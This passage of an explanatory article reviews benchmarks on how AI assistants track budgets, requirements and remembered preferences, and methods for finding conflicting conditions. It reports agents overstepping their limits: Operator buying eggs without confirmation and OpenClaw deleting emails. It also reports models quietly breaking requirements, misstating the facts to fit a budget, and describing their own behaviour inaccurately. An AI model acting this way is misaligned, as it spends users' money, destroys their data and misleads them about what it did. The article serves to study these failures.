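| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 57% | 73% | 53% |
| MiniMax M3 | 92% | 56% | 61% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 54% | 53% | 50% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 87% | 61% | 63% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 92% | 52% | 52% | 47% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 93% | 49% | 49% | 43% |
| Average | 92% | 57.44% | 57.16% | 52% |

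The paper abbreviates the names of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 as ANTH-O-4.6 and OAI-5.5. Both models, and Kimi K3, now have successors.

The models rarely lost track of who could eat what, but they were evidently much worse at letting those limits decide their answers. In one tracking scenario, a dinner guest no longer has trouble with dairy and another, who is allergic to shellfish, cancels. The model should drop both restrictions and still catch the pine nuts that would endanger a third guest. Models that managed this sort of task at least 87% of the time failed more than 40% of the scenarios in which two conditions conflicted.

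### The $750 camera

In one scenario, a user with an absolute maximum of $750 compares three cameras: a Sony at $1,150, a Fujifilm X-T30 II at $899 and a Canon at $679. Only the Canon is within the limit, but a friend has told the user that the Fujifilm's colours look just like old Kodachrome slides, and the user is clearly tempted.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in an earlier round with different models, recommended the Fujifilm and told the user to buy it used or refurbished. Nobody had mentioned used cameras or their prices. The model kept the $750 limit but changed the facts about the camera to make it seem to fit. GPT-5.5 also favored the $899 Fujifilm at first, but switched to the Canon once it was given the budget.

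Suggesting a used camera can be reasonable, but the assistant recommended the Fujifilm without a used price, as though the problem were solved. This error is harder for a user to notice than a plain overspend, because the answer seems to respect the budget. A good shop assistant might say that the Fujifilm is $149 over the limit when new and offer to look for a used one under $750.

In one scenario with a conflicting preference, a user has made every report in spreadsheets for eight years and now has four to deliver, one of which must be a live dashboard that executives can click to filter. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended Excel for all four, while GPT-5.5 suggested a dedicated tool for the dashboard and spreadsheets for the rest. Gemini made both the over-strict and over-loose errors by treating the user's habit as binding and the dashboard requirement as optional.

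Some conflicts are more debatable than the camera case. In another scenario, a parent has 500 yuan to spend on a children's camp, which can't clash with a Saturday swimming lesson. Only Camp Gamma meets both limits, but the parent hears good things about Camp Beta and finally asks for it. People may relax their own limits, and perhaps the parent has decided that Beta's art classes are worth the extra money. Still, a helpful assistant would mention the cost and the clash with swimming before going ahead, since the parent may have forgotten them.

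### The same facts in one message

Chen, Li and colleagues tested whether the conversation itself caused the failures. They took cases that four models had consistently failed in the earlier round and put all the user's facts, constraints and the final question into a single prompt. If the models still failed, the task was probably too hard for them however the user presented it.

With everything in one prompt, the models solved 78.1% of the collision cases they had failed before, and 54.7% of the cases with a preference against a rule. So in most of the collision cases, they could work out the right answer but didn't after a long conversation. The researchers think that models commit themselves during the conversation, for example by praising the Fujifilm, and that these commitments outweigh the limit.

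When a single prompt gave all the facts at once, the models passed only 73% of the conflicting-preference cases they had originally passed. Some of the 54.7% may therefore reflect different presentations suiting different cases, more than harm from the conversation. For collisions, the models again passed 92% of the cases they had originally passed, so the evidence of harm is stronger there.

Before a purchase, a user may therefore benefit from starting a new conversation and listing the budget, the other requirements and the options in one message.

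Reminding the model within the same conversation did much less. The researchers tried telling four models to keep track of the user's requirements, to summarise them as they went, or to check the final answer. Summaries raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 7.3 points, and checking raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 4.7 points, but the same measures lowered the scores of other models. No measure raised the average pass rate across the four models by more than 0.6 points.

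One of the failures shows why a list of requirements isn't enough. A user who generally liked doing home repairs needed a new 200-amp electrical panel. The model with instructions to preserve all the user's statements remembered this preference accurately but treated it as a firm rule. It recommended that the user replace the panel personally instead of hiring a licensed electrician.

### When no single step breaks the limit

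Models did worst in scenarios where a request grows until it exceeds what the user can manage, passing 24.61% of them on average. In one example, the owner of a small bakery, who has two part-time employees and takes in about $8,000 a month, wants to work with a nearby coffee shop. Over the conversation she adds deliveries at six every morning, an exclusive seasonal menu, a staffed counter, catering, an online store and subscription boxes. Then she asks for a timetable to launch it all.

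Each addition sounds reasonable, and a model can accept them all without ever being asked to approve the total. Likewise, in the furniture case, the bed frame and mattress were each affordable but together exceeded the budget. The bakery case has no prices to add up, however, so the model has to infer that two part-time workers can't do all this. When the researchers put the facts of such cases into one prompt, the models succeeded on only 34% of the cases they had previously failed.

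Whether an assistant should refuse a timetable in such a case is partly a matter of opinion, since the bakery owner might be planning to hire people. The benchmark's criteria reflect its designers' view of a good answer. In a separate check of 100 scenarios, human reviewers fully accepted 87, and they agreed with the automatic grading in only about 88–90% of the cases they examined. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but errors of this size can't explain a fall from 92% to 57%.

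Chen, Li and colleagues describe TurnFlow as a stress test, with scenarios written to contain a trap, and caution that it doesn't estimate how common such situations are in everyday use. A pass rate of 57% on collisions means that these models often fail to uphold a limit when it matters most, which is when the user and the model both favor an option that breaks it. It doesn't mean that an assistant breaks 43% of its users' limits, since many conversations contain no such option.

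### Two agents that acted without permission

Benchmarks count mistakes that cost nobody anything. For mistakes with real money or real data, the evidence so far is mostly individual accounts.

In a 2025 Washington Post column, Geoffrey Fowler described asking Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery charges, without checking with him. This broke a limit on what it could do, because Fowler had asked it to find eggs, not buy them, and OpenAI had designed it to get the user's confirmation before a purchase. He hadn't set a price limit, so the $31 didn't exceed one.

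In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described a failure with OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. She had told it to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. This worked on a small test inbox, but the agent began deleting messages when she used it on her real one. By her account, the large inbox produced more text than the model could hold at once, so the software condensed the earlier conversation into a summary and lost her instruction to wait.

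That loss is more drastic than the ones in TurnFlow, because Yue's agent no longer had the instruction at all, whereas the model that recommended the used Fujifilm could still have read the $750 limit in the conversation. Her successful trial gave her false confidence, because a small inbox never triggers the summary. A test of whether an agent respects a spending limit therefore needs a task as long as the real one, with the limit stated at the start.

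## When do assistants treat a wish as a requirement?

An assistant can stay within a user's budget and still serve her badly by insisting on things she would happily give up. This seldom costs her money directly, but it can keep her from learning about a better option.

### What the error looks like

In the plainest case, the assistant wrongly reports that nothing matches. In the earlier search for a $150 hotel, the assistant rejected every option because it treated breakfast and a short walk as requirements. A user who believes such a report may raise her price limit to get something she had already offered to do without.

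An assistant can also discard a much better option over a minor wish. A cyclist looking for a used bike mentions that green would be nice. The assistant searches only for green bikes and recommends one for $400 with worn brakes. The cyclist never sees a nearly new black one listed for $300.

Assistants that remember past conversations can apply a user's preference to a task where it doesn't belong. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent whose stored profile includes a liking for high-protein food. The parent asks for fresh, healthy dishes for a child who has started to enjoy vegetables. GPT-4.1 suggested five dishes, each with a source of protein such as chicken, tofu, beef or shrimp.

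A user who is told that nothing matches may wonder whether the search was too narrow. The cyclist has less reason to suspect this, because the assistant found a green bike, as requested. The parent can see the chicken, but not the simpler vegetable dishes that GPT-4.1 left out. To discover the error, they would have to repeat the search without the wish, and a plausible answer gives them no reason to do so.

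Researchers have mostly studied remembered preferences, so there is little evidence on how often assistants wrongly report that nothing matches. To measure this, researchers would need a catalogue in which they know every option that meets a request's requirements, and requests that also include wishes none of those options fulfils.

### Wrong context or too much weight

An assistant can misuse a remembered preference by applying it where it is irrelevant or by treating it as a requirement. Suppose the assistant knows that a user likes spicy food. If she asks for somewhere to hold her toddler's birthday party, her taste is irrelevant and should have zero weight in the scoring formula. If she wants dinner for herself, her taste should help rank the options, but an assistant that considers only spicy restaurants is using it to define the feasible set.

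Feng and colleagues distinguish these cases by giving each preference one of three roles. The assistant should *ignore* a preference that has no bearing on the request. A preference that can improve the answer but isn't essential should *support* it, like a soft preference. A preference that the answer must meet should *dominate*, like a hard constraint. Feng and colleagues call it a "filter bubble" when a preference dominates an answer but should have been ignored or given only a supporting role.

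The RPEval benchmark has 953 human-checked test cases. In one test, models read a single preference and a question and chose the preference's role. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

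GPT-4.1 correctly classified nearly every requirement but only a third of the wishes. The scores don't show how it classified the rest, but it probably labelled most of them as requirements, because it seldom chose "ignore" even when that was the right answer.

The results were different when the models wrote full answers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 handled every supporting preference acceptably, but they left out an irrelevant one in only 6–7% of cases. One reason may be that a written answer can include some suggestions that fit the preference and others that don't. An agent that buys a single item or sets a search filter can't offer such a mix, so these results may understate the harm of giving a preference too much weight in shopping.

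All four models are now out of date. Feng and colleagues also suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their results support this only for written answers. When the models just had to choose a role, the smallest one, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst.

### "Female if possible"

The clearest evidence on whether models give a wish too much weight comes from a test of *LLM judges*, the language models that researchers use to grade other models' answers. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 scenarios, each a conversation of about 27 turns that usually covers more than one task. By the user's last request, something she mentioned earlier may still hold, carry over to a related task, or no longer apply. The researchers labelled its role in advance as "ignore", "support" or "dominate".

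Each scenario has two possible answers. One uses the history properly, and the other contains a planned error of one of nine kinds. A judge reads the conversation and one of the answers, then decides whether the answer is right, uses what the user said too little, or uses it too much.

In one scenario, a woman with severe social anxiety can accept only private, one-on-one sessions, and she once mentioned that she prefers female practitioners "if possible". Later she urgently needs a dermatologist, and the assistant wrongly promises to put her preference for a woman "front and center". Everything it mentions about her is true, but it ranks a wish above both the urgency and her requirement for privacy. She could wait weeks for a female dermatologist, or get an appointment without the privacy she needs. The assistant would do better to look for a prompt, private appointment and choose a woman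 if one was available.

Liu and colleagues call this error *over-dominance*. In the opposite error, *underweighting*, the answer mentions a condition that applies but gives it too little weight. One user's car breaks down at 4:15, and she has to collect her daughter from daycare by 5:30. The faulty answer mentions the deadline, then suggests she use the time to work on two or three things at once.

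The table shows how often four judges noticed each error, and how often they wrongly objected to a good answer. A fifth judge, Claude Opus 4.6, took part, but the published version leaves out its results.

| Judge | Caught over-dominance | Caught underweighting | Objected to a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 93.2% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5 | 27.7% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.5% | 93.2% | 10.9% |
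| Qwen3-32B | 10.6% | 63.6% | 2.5% |

A judge gets credit here for either kind of objection, so it could call the dermatologist answer too personal or not personal enough. Even so, the best judge, Kimi K2.5, missed more than half of the over-dominance errors. It caught the most partly because it objects more readily, and it also rejected a quarter of the good answers.

Underweighting may be easier to catch because it often leaves a visible contradiction, as when an assistant mentions a deadline and then ignores it. Judges caught about 71% of these errors even when they saw only the final request and the answer. The comparison is also based on only 47 cases of over-dominance and 44 of underweighting.

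When Liu and colleagues highlighted the turns that mattered, the share of all errors the judges caught rose by only 1.5–4 percentage points, so finding the relevant facts was not their main difficulty. Three of the four judges also did clearly worse on questions about how strongly or how broadly a preference should apply than on questions about whose preference it was or whether it was still current.

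### How well people did

Two people judged 200 of the same answers and agreed on 83.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72. In a separate exercise, they assigned the roles themselves without seeing the benchmark's. They initially agreed with each other on only 70% of the roles, so the line between a wish and a requirement isn't always clear to people either. After they settled their differences, 86.3% of their choices matched the benchmark's.

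The study reports a human score for over-dominance only in combination with underweighting and the use of outdated information. People caught 81% of this group on average, while the four judges caught 29–71% of the same 24 cases. People had an advantage, though, because they read these cases in a separate round and could guess what sort of error to expect.

People caught 94% of the answers that neglected a preference, but only 56% of those that added something irrelevant or unfounded. They were looking for such errors and could see the whole conversation, so an ordinary user who just wants an answer would probably miss more.

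Training on LLM judges' verdicts might make assistants over-strict, though Liu and colleagues didn't train a model to test this. If a company used these verdicts as rewards, a model would usually lose reward for treating a condition as optional but keep it after treating a wish as a requirement. The same judges also missed 42–81% of the answers that omitted or violated a preference that applied, which could instead teach a model to neglect preferences.

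How a company uses the judges would also matter. The judges picked the good answer over the faulty one 89% of the time when they saw both side by side, but scored it higher in only 63% of pairs when they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. Training on side-by-side comparisons might therefore avoid much of the problem.

### Remembered tastes in the wrong place

Most studies of over-personalization examine whether an assistant should have used a preference at all. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had models write formal messages, such as a loan application or a letter to a tax officer. The models had a memory of about 152 facts about the user, including five writing preferences. Some of these preferences, such as bold formatting, suited the message, while others, such as a humorous tone, plainly didn't.

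Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as "globally enforceable rules". Gemini 3 Pro applied 86.48% of the preferences it should have left out, and GPT-5.2, the best of the leading models, applied 40.95%. One loan application began by greeting the bank's officer as a "Financial Wizard", and a message to an insurance agent was signed "Rambo", the nickname the user liked the assistant to use. Forgetting wasn't the cause, since all ten models could list the user's preferences perfectly when asked.

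That describes an over-strict reading, but the test covers only contexts where the preference doesn't belong. A joke is wrong in a loan application however much weight the preference gets, so the results can't show whether a model would let a liking for jokes outweigh something more important where jokes are welcome. The researchers also kept only cases on which all three annotators agreed, and real requests are often less clear-cut.

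*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants with and without memory on 1,700 questions. Adding memory lowered scores by 26.2–61.1%. This range overstates the problem of assistants applying users' tastes where they don't belong, because more than half of the questions test whether answers are repetitive, and others test whether the assistant flatters the user or accepts false claims.

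The questions unrelated to the user's interests are more relevant. GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 on them without a memory and between 38 and 78 with one, depending on the memory system. The 99.9 is unsurprising, since an assistant that knows nothing about a user can hardly bring up her hobbies. But the spread among the memory systems shows that their design matters. The simplest of the four, which looks up related passages from past conversations, did the least harm.

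*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also tested memory systems, and found that some models over-personalized more with a memory system and others less. This doesn't contradict OP-Bench, because the models without a memory system in *PersonaMem-v3* read the user's whole history instead, so they had plenty of personal details to misuse.

### Limits that no longer apply

An assistant can also keep applying a remembered hard constraint after the user has dropped it. In another PersEvalBench scenario, a user looking for a degree course insists that it be fully online, because their working hours are unpredictable. The user's employer then introduces a regular evening shift, and the user says a mix of online and classroom teaching is now fine. The faulty answer still excludes every course that isn't fully online.

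The user set a real limit by calling online study "non-negotiable", but later accepted the alternative in passing. The assistant understood the original words correctly, but still applying them removes good courses from the search, just as an over-strict reading would. A model that goes by emphasis will follow the wrong instruction, because the old statement is more forceful than the new one. The four judges caught between 26% and 77% of the answers that relied on outdated information.

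PersonaMem-v3 counts reliance on an expired or contradicted preference as an outright failure. It separates lasting tastes from needs that end with a trip or a purchase. A lasting taste requires at least 20 clear signals, such as likes or saves, or about 100 weaker ones, such as lingering over a post. A short-term need requires only three clear signals. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues chose these thresholds for their own dataset, but a shopping assistant could also require much more evidence before treating a preference as lasting. One purchase of a green bike would then be too little evidence that the user wants green things.

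### Models decide differently when they also have to answer

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) found in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* that when a model applies an unsuitable preference, it can usually tell that the preference is out of place. They gave four models the cases from BenchPreS and RPEval and first asked only whether each preference should apply. Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS. But when it had to write the message, it applied those same preferences so strongly that its answers scored 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst.

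The researchers then asked the models to label each preference "apply" or "suppress" and write the answer immediately afterwards. Labeling often got worse. Ministral-3-8B correctly suppressed 84% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS when it only had to decide, but just 19% when it also had to answer. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, more errors came from following a wrong label than from failing to follow a correct one.

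To see what had changed, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly a model leaned towards each label:

**s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)**

A positive score means the model leans towards applying the preference. The researchers compared this score under three sets of instructions, which told the model only to decide, to decide and write the fixed phrase "Task completed.", or to decide and then write a personalized answer. They read the score before the model had written any of the answer, so only the instruction to write, not the writing itself, could have affected the score.

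The instruction to answer raised the score in all 12 combinations, by 0.3 to 5.2. The fixed phrase raised it by 0.2 at most and often lowered it. Jang and colleagues call the instruction's effect a *generation-induced apply bias*. For Ministral-3-8B on BenchPreS, the average shift was about 3. A shift of that size would raise a 12% probability of "apply" to about 74%, and the preference would go into the answer.

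The models lowered their threshold for applying both suitable and unsuitable preferences. In 11 of the 12 combinations, they remained about as good at scoring suitable preferences above unsuitable ones.

This suggests measuring the average shift on some spare cases and subtracting it from each score. On BenchPreS, this correction raised the share of unsuitable preferences that Ministral-3-8B suppressed from 15% to 71%, and Gemma's from 86% to 95%. On RPEval the gains were smaller, and Gemma's decisions on directly stated preferences didn't improve. The method also requires access to the model's internal scores, which a company renting a model may not have.

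Another remedy is to make the decision in a separate call. The model first labels the preferences in response to a prompt that doesn't mention an answer, and then receives those labels with the request to write. The table shows how strongly unsuitable preferences came through in the BenchPreS messages, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

| Model | Writes straight away | Decides and writes in one call | Decides in a separate call |
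|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 9.33 | 8.62 | 2.71 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 9.04 | 6.87 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.51 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9.44 | 1.83 | 1.06 |

Using a separate call didn't make the messages much less personal where personal touches were welcome. Gemma's score for using suitable preferences stayed the same, and the other three models' scores rose. The method helped less when a model had to infer the preferences from earlier dialogue, where the scores were still between 4.9 and 6.2, compared with 6.2 to 7.3 when the models wrote straight away.

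Reasoning models made the same kind of mistake, and a larger reasoning budget left GPT-OSS-20B's results essentially unchanged.

Jang and colleagues merged "support" and "dominate" into the single label "apply", so their study explains why assistants use preferences in the wrong context, but not why they give a relevant wish too much weight. A shopping assistant would need to decide whether to ignore each remembered preference, rank products by it or filter products by it. The same bias might lead the assistant to filter by wishes, but the study can't show whether it does.

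### The pull of words already in the prompt

Feng and colleagues propose a different cause, which they call *attraction bias*. Language models write by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next, and words already in the prompt become more likely. A stored preference adds its words to the prompt even when the preference is irrelevant.

In one example, the assistant has a stored preference saying that the user enjoys a lively home and often organises small reunions. The user asks for a Valentine's Day gift for a moody cat. The stored preference made words such as "reunion" and "lively" much more likely to appear in the answer, when they otherwise had almost no chance of appearing. The suggestions shifted towards a party, which would probably not suit the cat.

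This is one example, and the researchers chose the words to track by hand. It shows that a preference can distort an answer, but not how many errors arise this way. Hu and colleagues provide broader evidence. They measured attention, meaning how heavily a model draws on each part of its input, and found that, after adjusting for length, models gave remembered facts more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The memory systems also kept supplying facts when nothing in memory was relevant. Heavy attention doesn't prove that the facts caused the errors, but both findings are consistent with that explanation.

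The apply bias and attraction bias could both contribute. A model may apply a preference too readily, and the preference's wording may then push the answer further toward that preference.

Feng and colleagues' remedy, RP-Reasoner, makes the model work out the role of each preference before it answers. The model ranks the three roles by how well the user's wording fits each one and by how likely each was beforehand, then picks the role with the best combined rank. The earlier formula for hard and soft conditions uses the same two criteria. The parent who asked for vegetable dishes, for example, would probably have mentioned protein if it had to be in every dish.

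RP-Reasoner raised the share of irrelevant preferences that GPT-4.1 correctly ignored from 26% to 70%. It also raised the share of supporting preferences that GPT-4.1 recognised from 34% to 70%, and GPT-5's from 56% to 84%. Both models remained almost as good at recognising real requirements. There is little other direct evidence that a remedy can help assistants judge how much weight a preference deserves, as well as whether it fits the context. However, Qwen2.5-7B's recognition of wishes fell from 74% to 52%.

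Feng and colleagues also report that RP-Reasoner resolved about 80% of the failures they collected from a large commercial assistant. In these cases, answers produced with RP-Reasoner gave 83% of the individual preferences the right role, but answers from an ordinary prompt already did so for 55%.

### Telling the model to be selective

The cheapest remedy is an instruction to use only the preferences that suit the task. Yoon and colleagues tried this with four models:

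| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

With the instruction, Gemini went from worst to best and lost only 4 points on suitable preferences, so its original score reflects its default behavior more than its ability. The instruction also changed the effect of reasoning. Without the instruction, versions of a model that reason before answering applied more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. When given the instruction, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B applied more suitable preferences and fewer unsuitable ones than the non-reasoning version.

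Such instructions don't always work. On the commercial assistant's failures, a reminder that some preferences might be inappropriate cut the share that the model handled correctly from 55% to 24%. The formal letters in BenchPreS have conventions that a model can follow when prompted, but everyday questions about food or gifts often don't.

Hu and colleagues tested five ways to screen or condense memories before the model answers. The stronger methods improved results on OP-Bench by up to 20%, but often made the assistant worse at recalling facts about the user, by up to 8.5%. The gentler methods left recall intact but improved OP-Bench results by at most 6.7%. Losing a memory of a green bike would hardly matter for a shopping assistant, but the same screening could remove the memory of a user's nut allergy.

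## What should an assistant do when no option meets every requirement?

An assistant can interpret every requirement and preference correctly and still find no suitable option. Suppose a user needs a hotel that costs $150 a night or less, is within 500 m of the station, includes breakfast and accepts her dog. If all four are requirements and no hotel meets them, her request is infeasible. She has to change the request or go without a hotel, and the assistant can help her decide which to do.

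### Three poor responses

The simplest response is to report that nothing matches, but that doesn't tell the user what to change. With four conditions, there are 14 ways to drop some but not all of them, and she has no reason to try one before another. She might book a kennel for the dog and then find that no hotel meets the other three conditions.

An assistant might also drop a condition without saying so and present the result as a match. If it drops a traveler's requirement that the place accept dogs, she may not find out until she checks in.

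Asking her to start again with different requirements is more open, but she still has to guess which ones to change. She may also give up more than she needs to, for example by raising her limit to $250 when $175 would be enough.

*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in a test where agents help simulated users find social services in Indiana, such as food aid. In half of the 240 conversations, a search using the user's first choice of day, place or other condition returns nothing. The user would accept an alternative but mentions it only if the agent asks about changing that condition.

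All seven models did worse when no service matched the original conditions and those conditions had to change. GPT-5.4 chose the right service in 72.5% of conversations where the original conditions had a match, but in only 55.8% where they had to change. Qwen3.7-Max fell from 82.5% to 52.5%. Agents stopped after a search returned nothing, broadened the search too far, or left out earlier conditions when they tried again. The benchmark allows only eight turns, and GPT-5.4 used about seven on average when a change was needed, so the cap may explain part of the drop.

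Models also differ in how openly they handle a conflict. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and used a language model to classify their behavior. They also asked 14 of the models, ten times each, what they usually do when they can't meet all of a user's requirements. Every model answered each time that it explains the conflict and offers an alternative. In the tasks, the 14 models did this in 42.8% of such cases on average.

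| Model | Explained the conflict and offered an alternative |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% |

Qwen's models, and especially Google's, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. Asking a model how it handles conflicts evidently can't replace testing it.

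### A better sequence

The assistant should find out which requirements conflict, tell the user, and propose the smallest change she is likely to accept. If the change affects a hard constraint, the assistant should wait for her approval.

Before proposing any change, the assistant should check whether it has searched widely enough. In ATLAS, the travel-planning system by Choi and colleagues, one agent works out what else to look for when no plan is possible with the options collected so far. In one example, no accommodation in the chosen cities both offers a private room and accepts children under 10, so the agent suggests searching in another city. If the user left the choice of city open, this solves the problem without asking her to give anything up.

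### Finding the conditions that conflict

A *conflict set* is a group of conditions that no available option meets together. It is *minimal* if removing any one condition leaves a group that some option meets. The assistant should tell the user about a minimal conflict set because every condition in it contributes to the problem.

Suppose the search for the user with the dog covers these four hotels:

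| Hotel | Price | Distance | Breakfast | Accepts dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | $140 | 300 m | no | yes |
| F | $175 | 200 m | yes | yes |
| G | $130 | 1.2 km | yes | yes |
| H | $110 | 2 km | no | no |

To find a minimal conflict set by hand, you can remove one condition and search again. If there is still no match, you leave that condition out for good. If a hotel appears, you put the condition back. You then repeat this for each of the other conditions.

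| Take out | Conditions still in the search | Match | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Price, distance, breakfast | None | Leave it out |
| Breakfast | Price, distance | E | Put it back |
| Distance | Price, breakfast | G | Put it back |
| Price | Distance, breakfast | F | Put it back |

The minimal conflict set is price, distance and breakfast. Bringing the dog isn't part of the conflict, so the assistant has no reason to suggest leaving it at home. The user can go without breakfast at E, pay $25 over her limit at F, or stay 700 m beyond her distance limit at G. All three hotels accept dogs.

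### When there is more than one conflict

In the hotel example, changing any one of the three conditions is enough because there is only one minimal conflict set. *Representative Explanations for Over-Constrained Problems* (O'Sullivan, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2007) shows how naming only one conflict can mislead a user when there are several.

Their example is a car buyer with a budget of 3,000 for extras. A roof rack, a convertible top and a CD player cost 500 each, and leather seats cost 2,600. The buyer wants all four, but a convertible can't have a roof rack. The leather seats also leave too little money for any other extra. This gives four minimal conflict sets:

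- roof rack and convertible
- budget, leather seats and roof rack
- budget, leather seats and convertible
- budget, leather seats and CD player

If the assistant mentions only the second, the buyer may give up the roof rack and expect the rest to work, but a convertible with leather seats still exceeds the budget. To make the request feasible, the buyer has to give up at least one condition from every minimal conflict set. The buyer can do this in five ways without giving up anything unnecessarily.

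O'Sullivan and colleagues propose showing a *representative* selection of these. Every condition that the buyer could keep appears as kept at least once, and every condition that the buyer might have to drop appears as dropped at least once. Three of the five are enough here:

| Keep | Give up |
|---|---|
| Convertible, CD player, leather seats | Budget, roof rack |
| Budget, roof rack, CD player | Convertible, leather seats |
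| Budget, leather seats | Roof rack, convertible, CD player |

A representative selection never needs more choices than there are conditions. With ten conditions, there can be as many as 252 ways to make the request satisfiable without giving up any condition unnecessarily, but the selection needs at most ten of them.

"Give up" can overstate the sacrifice when the condition is a number. The extras in the first row cost 3,600, so the buyer would only have to raise the budget by 600. An assistant should state the figure, because "drop your budget" sounds much worse than "spend 600 more".

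### QuickXplain

Testing conditions one at a time is slow when the list is long and each search takes time. Ulrich Junker's QuickXplain, published in 2004, can find a minimal conflict set with fewer searches. Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, explains how it repeatedly splits the list:

1. Search with all the conditions. If an option matches, there is no conflict.
2. Split the list into two halves and search with the first half alone.
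3. If nothing matches, the first half already contains a conflict, so discard the second half. If something matches, at least one condition in the second half is needed for the conflict. Keep the first half in force and split the second half in the same way until only the needed conditions remain.
4. Now examine the first half in the same way, keeping in force only the conditions found in the second half.
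5. Combine the conditions found in both halves.

In the hotel example, the first half of the conditions is price and distance, and the second half is breakfast and dogs. Hotel E meets the first half, so at least one condition in the second half is part of the conflict. No hotel meets the price, distance and breakfast conditions together, so breakfast is part of the conflict and the condition about dogs isn't needed to explain it.

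The method then returns to the first half, applying only the breakfast requirement. Some options meet that requirement. G meets the breakfast and price requirements, so the conflict must also include distance. F meets the breakfast and distance requirements, so the conflict must also include price. The result is the same set as before.

Counting the initial search, this takes six searches, while the method by hand takes five. QuickXplain saves searches on longer lists. If a request has 16 conditions and the only conflict is between the first and the last, QuickXplain needs 12 searches instead of 17. If the only conflict is between the first two, it needs six, because the first split removes eight conditions.

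Both methods assume that adding a condition never makes new options appear. This is true of an exact filter, but some shopping sites show near matches when nothing fits exactly. An assistant that counts those as results will misidentify which conditions conflict, so it must itself check each result against the conditions.

### Which change would the user accept?

An assistant can find the conflict without knowing which change is smallest. The user with the dog could pay $25 more, stay 700 m farther out or skip breakfast, and how these compare depends only on her priorities.

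*A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) gives an example from scheduling. Alice asks for a 90-minute meeting with Bob and Chris on Tuesday afternoon, but the three have no common slot that long. Some people would shorten the meeting to an hour, but Alice would rather have the full 90 minutes in the morning. The researchers' scheduling assistant, PTIME, shows several possible times, with a plain-language summary of what each one changes about the request. It then learns from the user's choice.

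Database researchers call this situation the *empty-answer problem*. They usually solve it through *query relaxation*, in which the system weakens or drops conditions until the query returns something. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) describes a 2014 system by Mottin and colleagues that proposes one relaxation at a time and uses the user's yes-or-no answers to choose the next. Such systems generally rely on a fixed rule or a general model of what people accept. Kurmaz wanted an agent to work out from the conversation which condition matters least to a particular user.

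The AWARE-US benchmark contains 122 car searches, all designed to return no results. Besides a fixed make, body style, transmission and type of drive, each search has two or four other conditions with hidden importance weights. The correct answer is to relax the condition with the lowest weight. A language model plays the user, based on a short description that expresses the weights in words.

In one dialogue, someone looking for a Chevrolet pickup calls a maximum price of $24,515 a "must-have". The person strongly prefers a large truck, would like one that runs on flex-fuel but doesn't insist on it, and describes 20 miles per gallon as "more of a 'nice floor' than a hard line". The price is clearly the wrong condition to relax, but a careful human listener might hesitate over whether to relax the fuel type or the mileage.

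Kurmaz tested three ways to infer the weights:

- **Scoring each answer as it comes.** The agent asks about one condition at a time and gives it a weight from 0 to 1, based only on that answer.
- **Scoring the whole dialogue.** The agent waits until the end and assigns all the weights together.
- **Comparing pairs.** The agent decides which of two conditions matters more, for every pair and in both orders, and then counts the wins. Four conditions require 12 comparisons.

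The comparison included a *greedy* method that doesn't use the user's priorities. It drops the condition whose removal leaves the fewest matching cars, as long as there is at least one. The table shows how often each method relaxed the right condition with Qwen3-8B, before any special training. The last row shows the expected result of picking a condition at random.

| Method | Four conditions, only one removal works | Four conditions, any removal works | Two conditions, either removal works |
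|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 46.3% | 55.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole dialogue | 65.9% | 40.0% | 65.9% |
| Pairs | 48.8% | 12.5% | 48.8% |
| Greedy | 43.9% | 12.5% | 48.8% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 50% |

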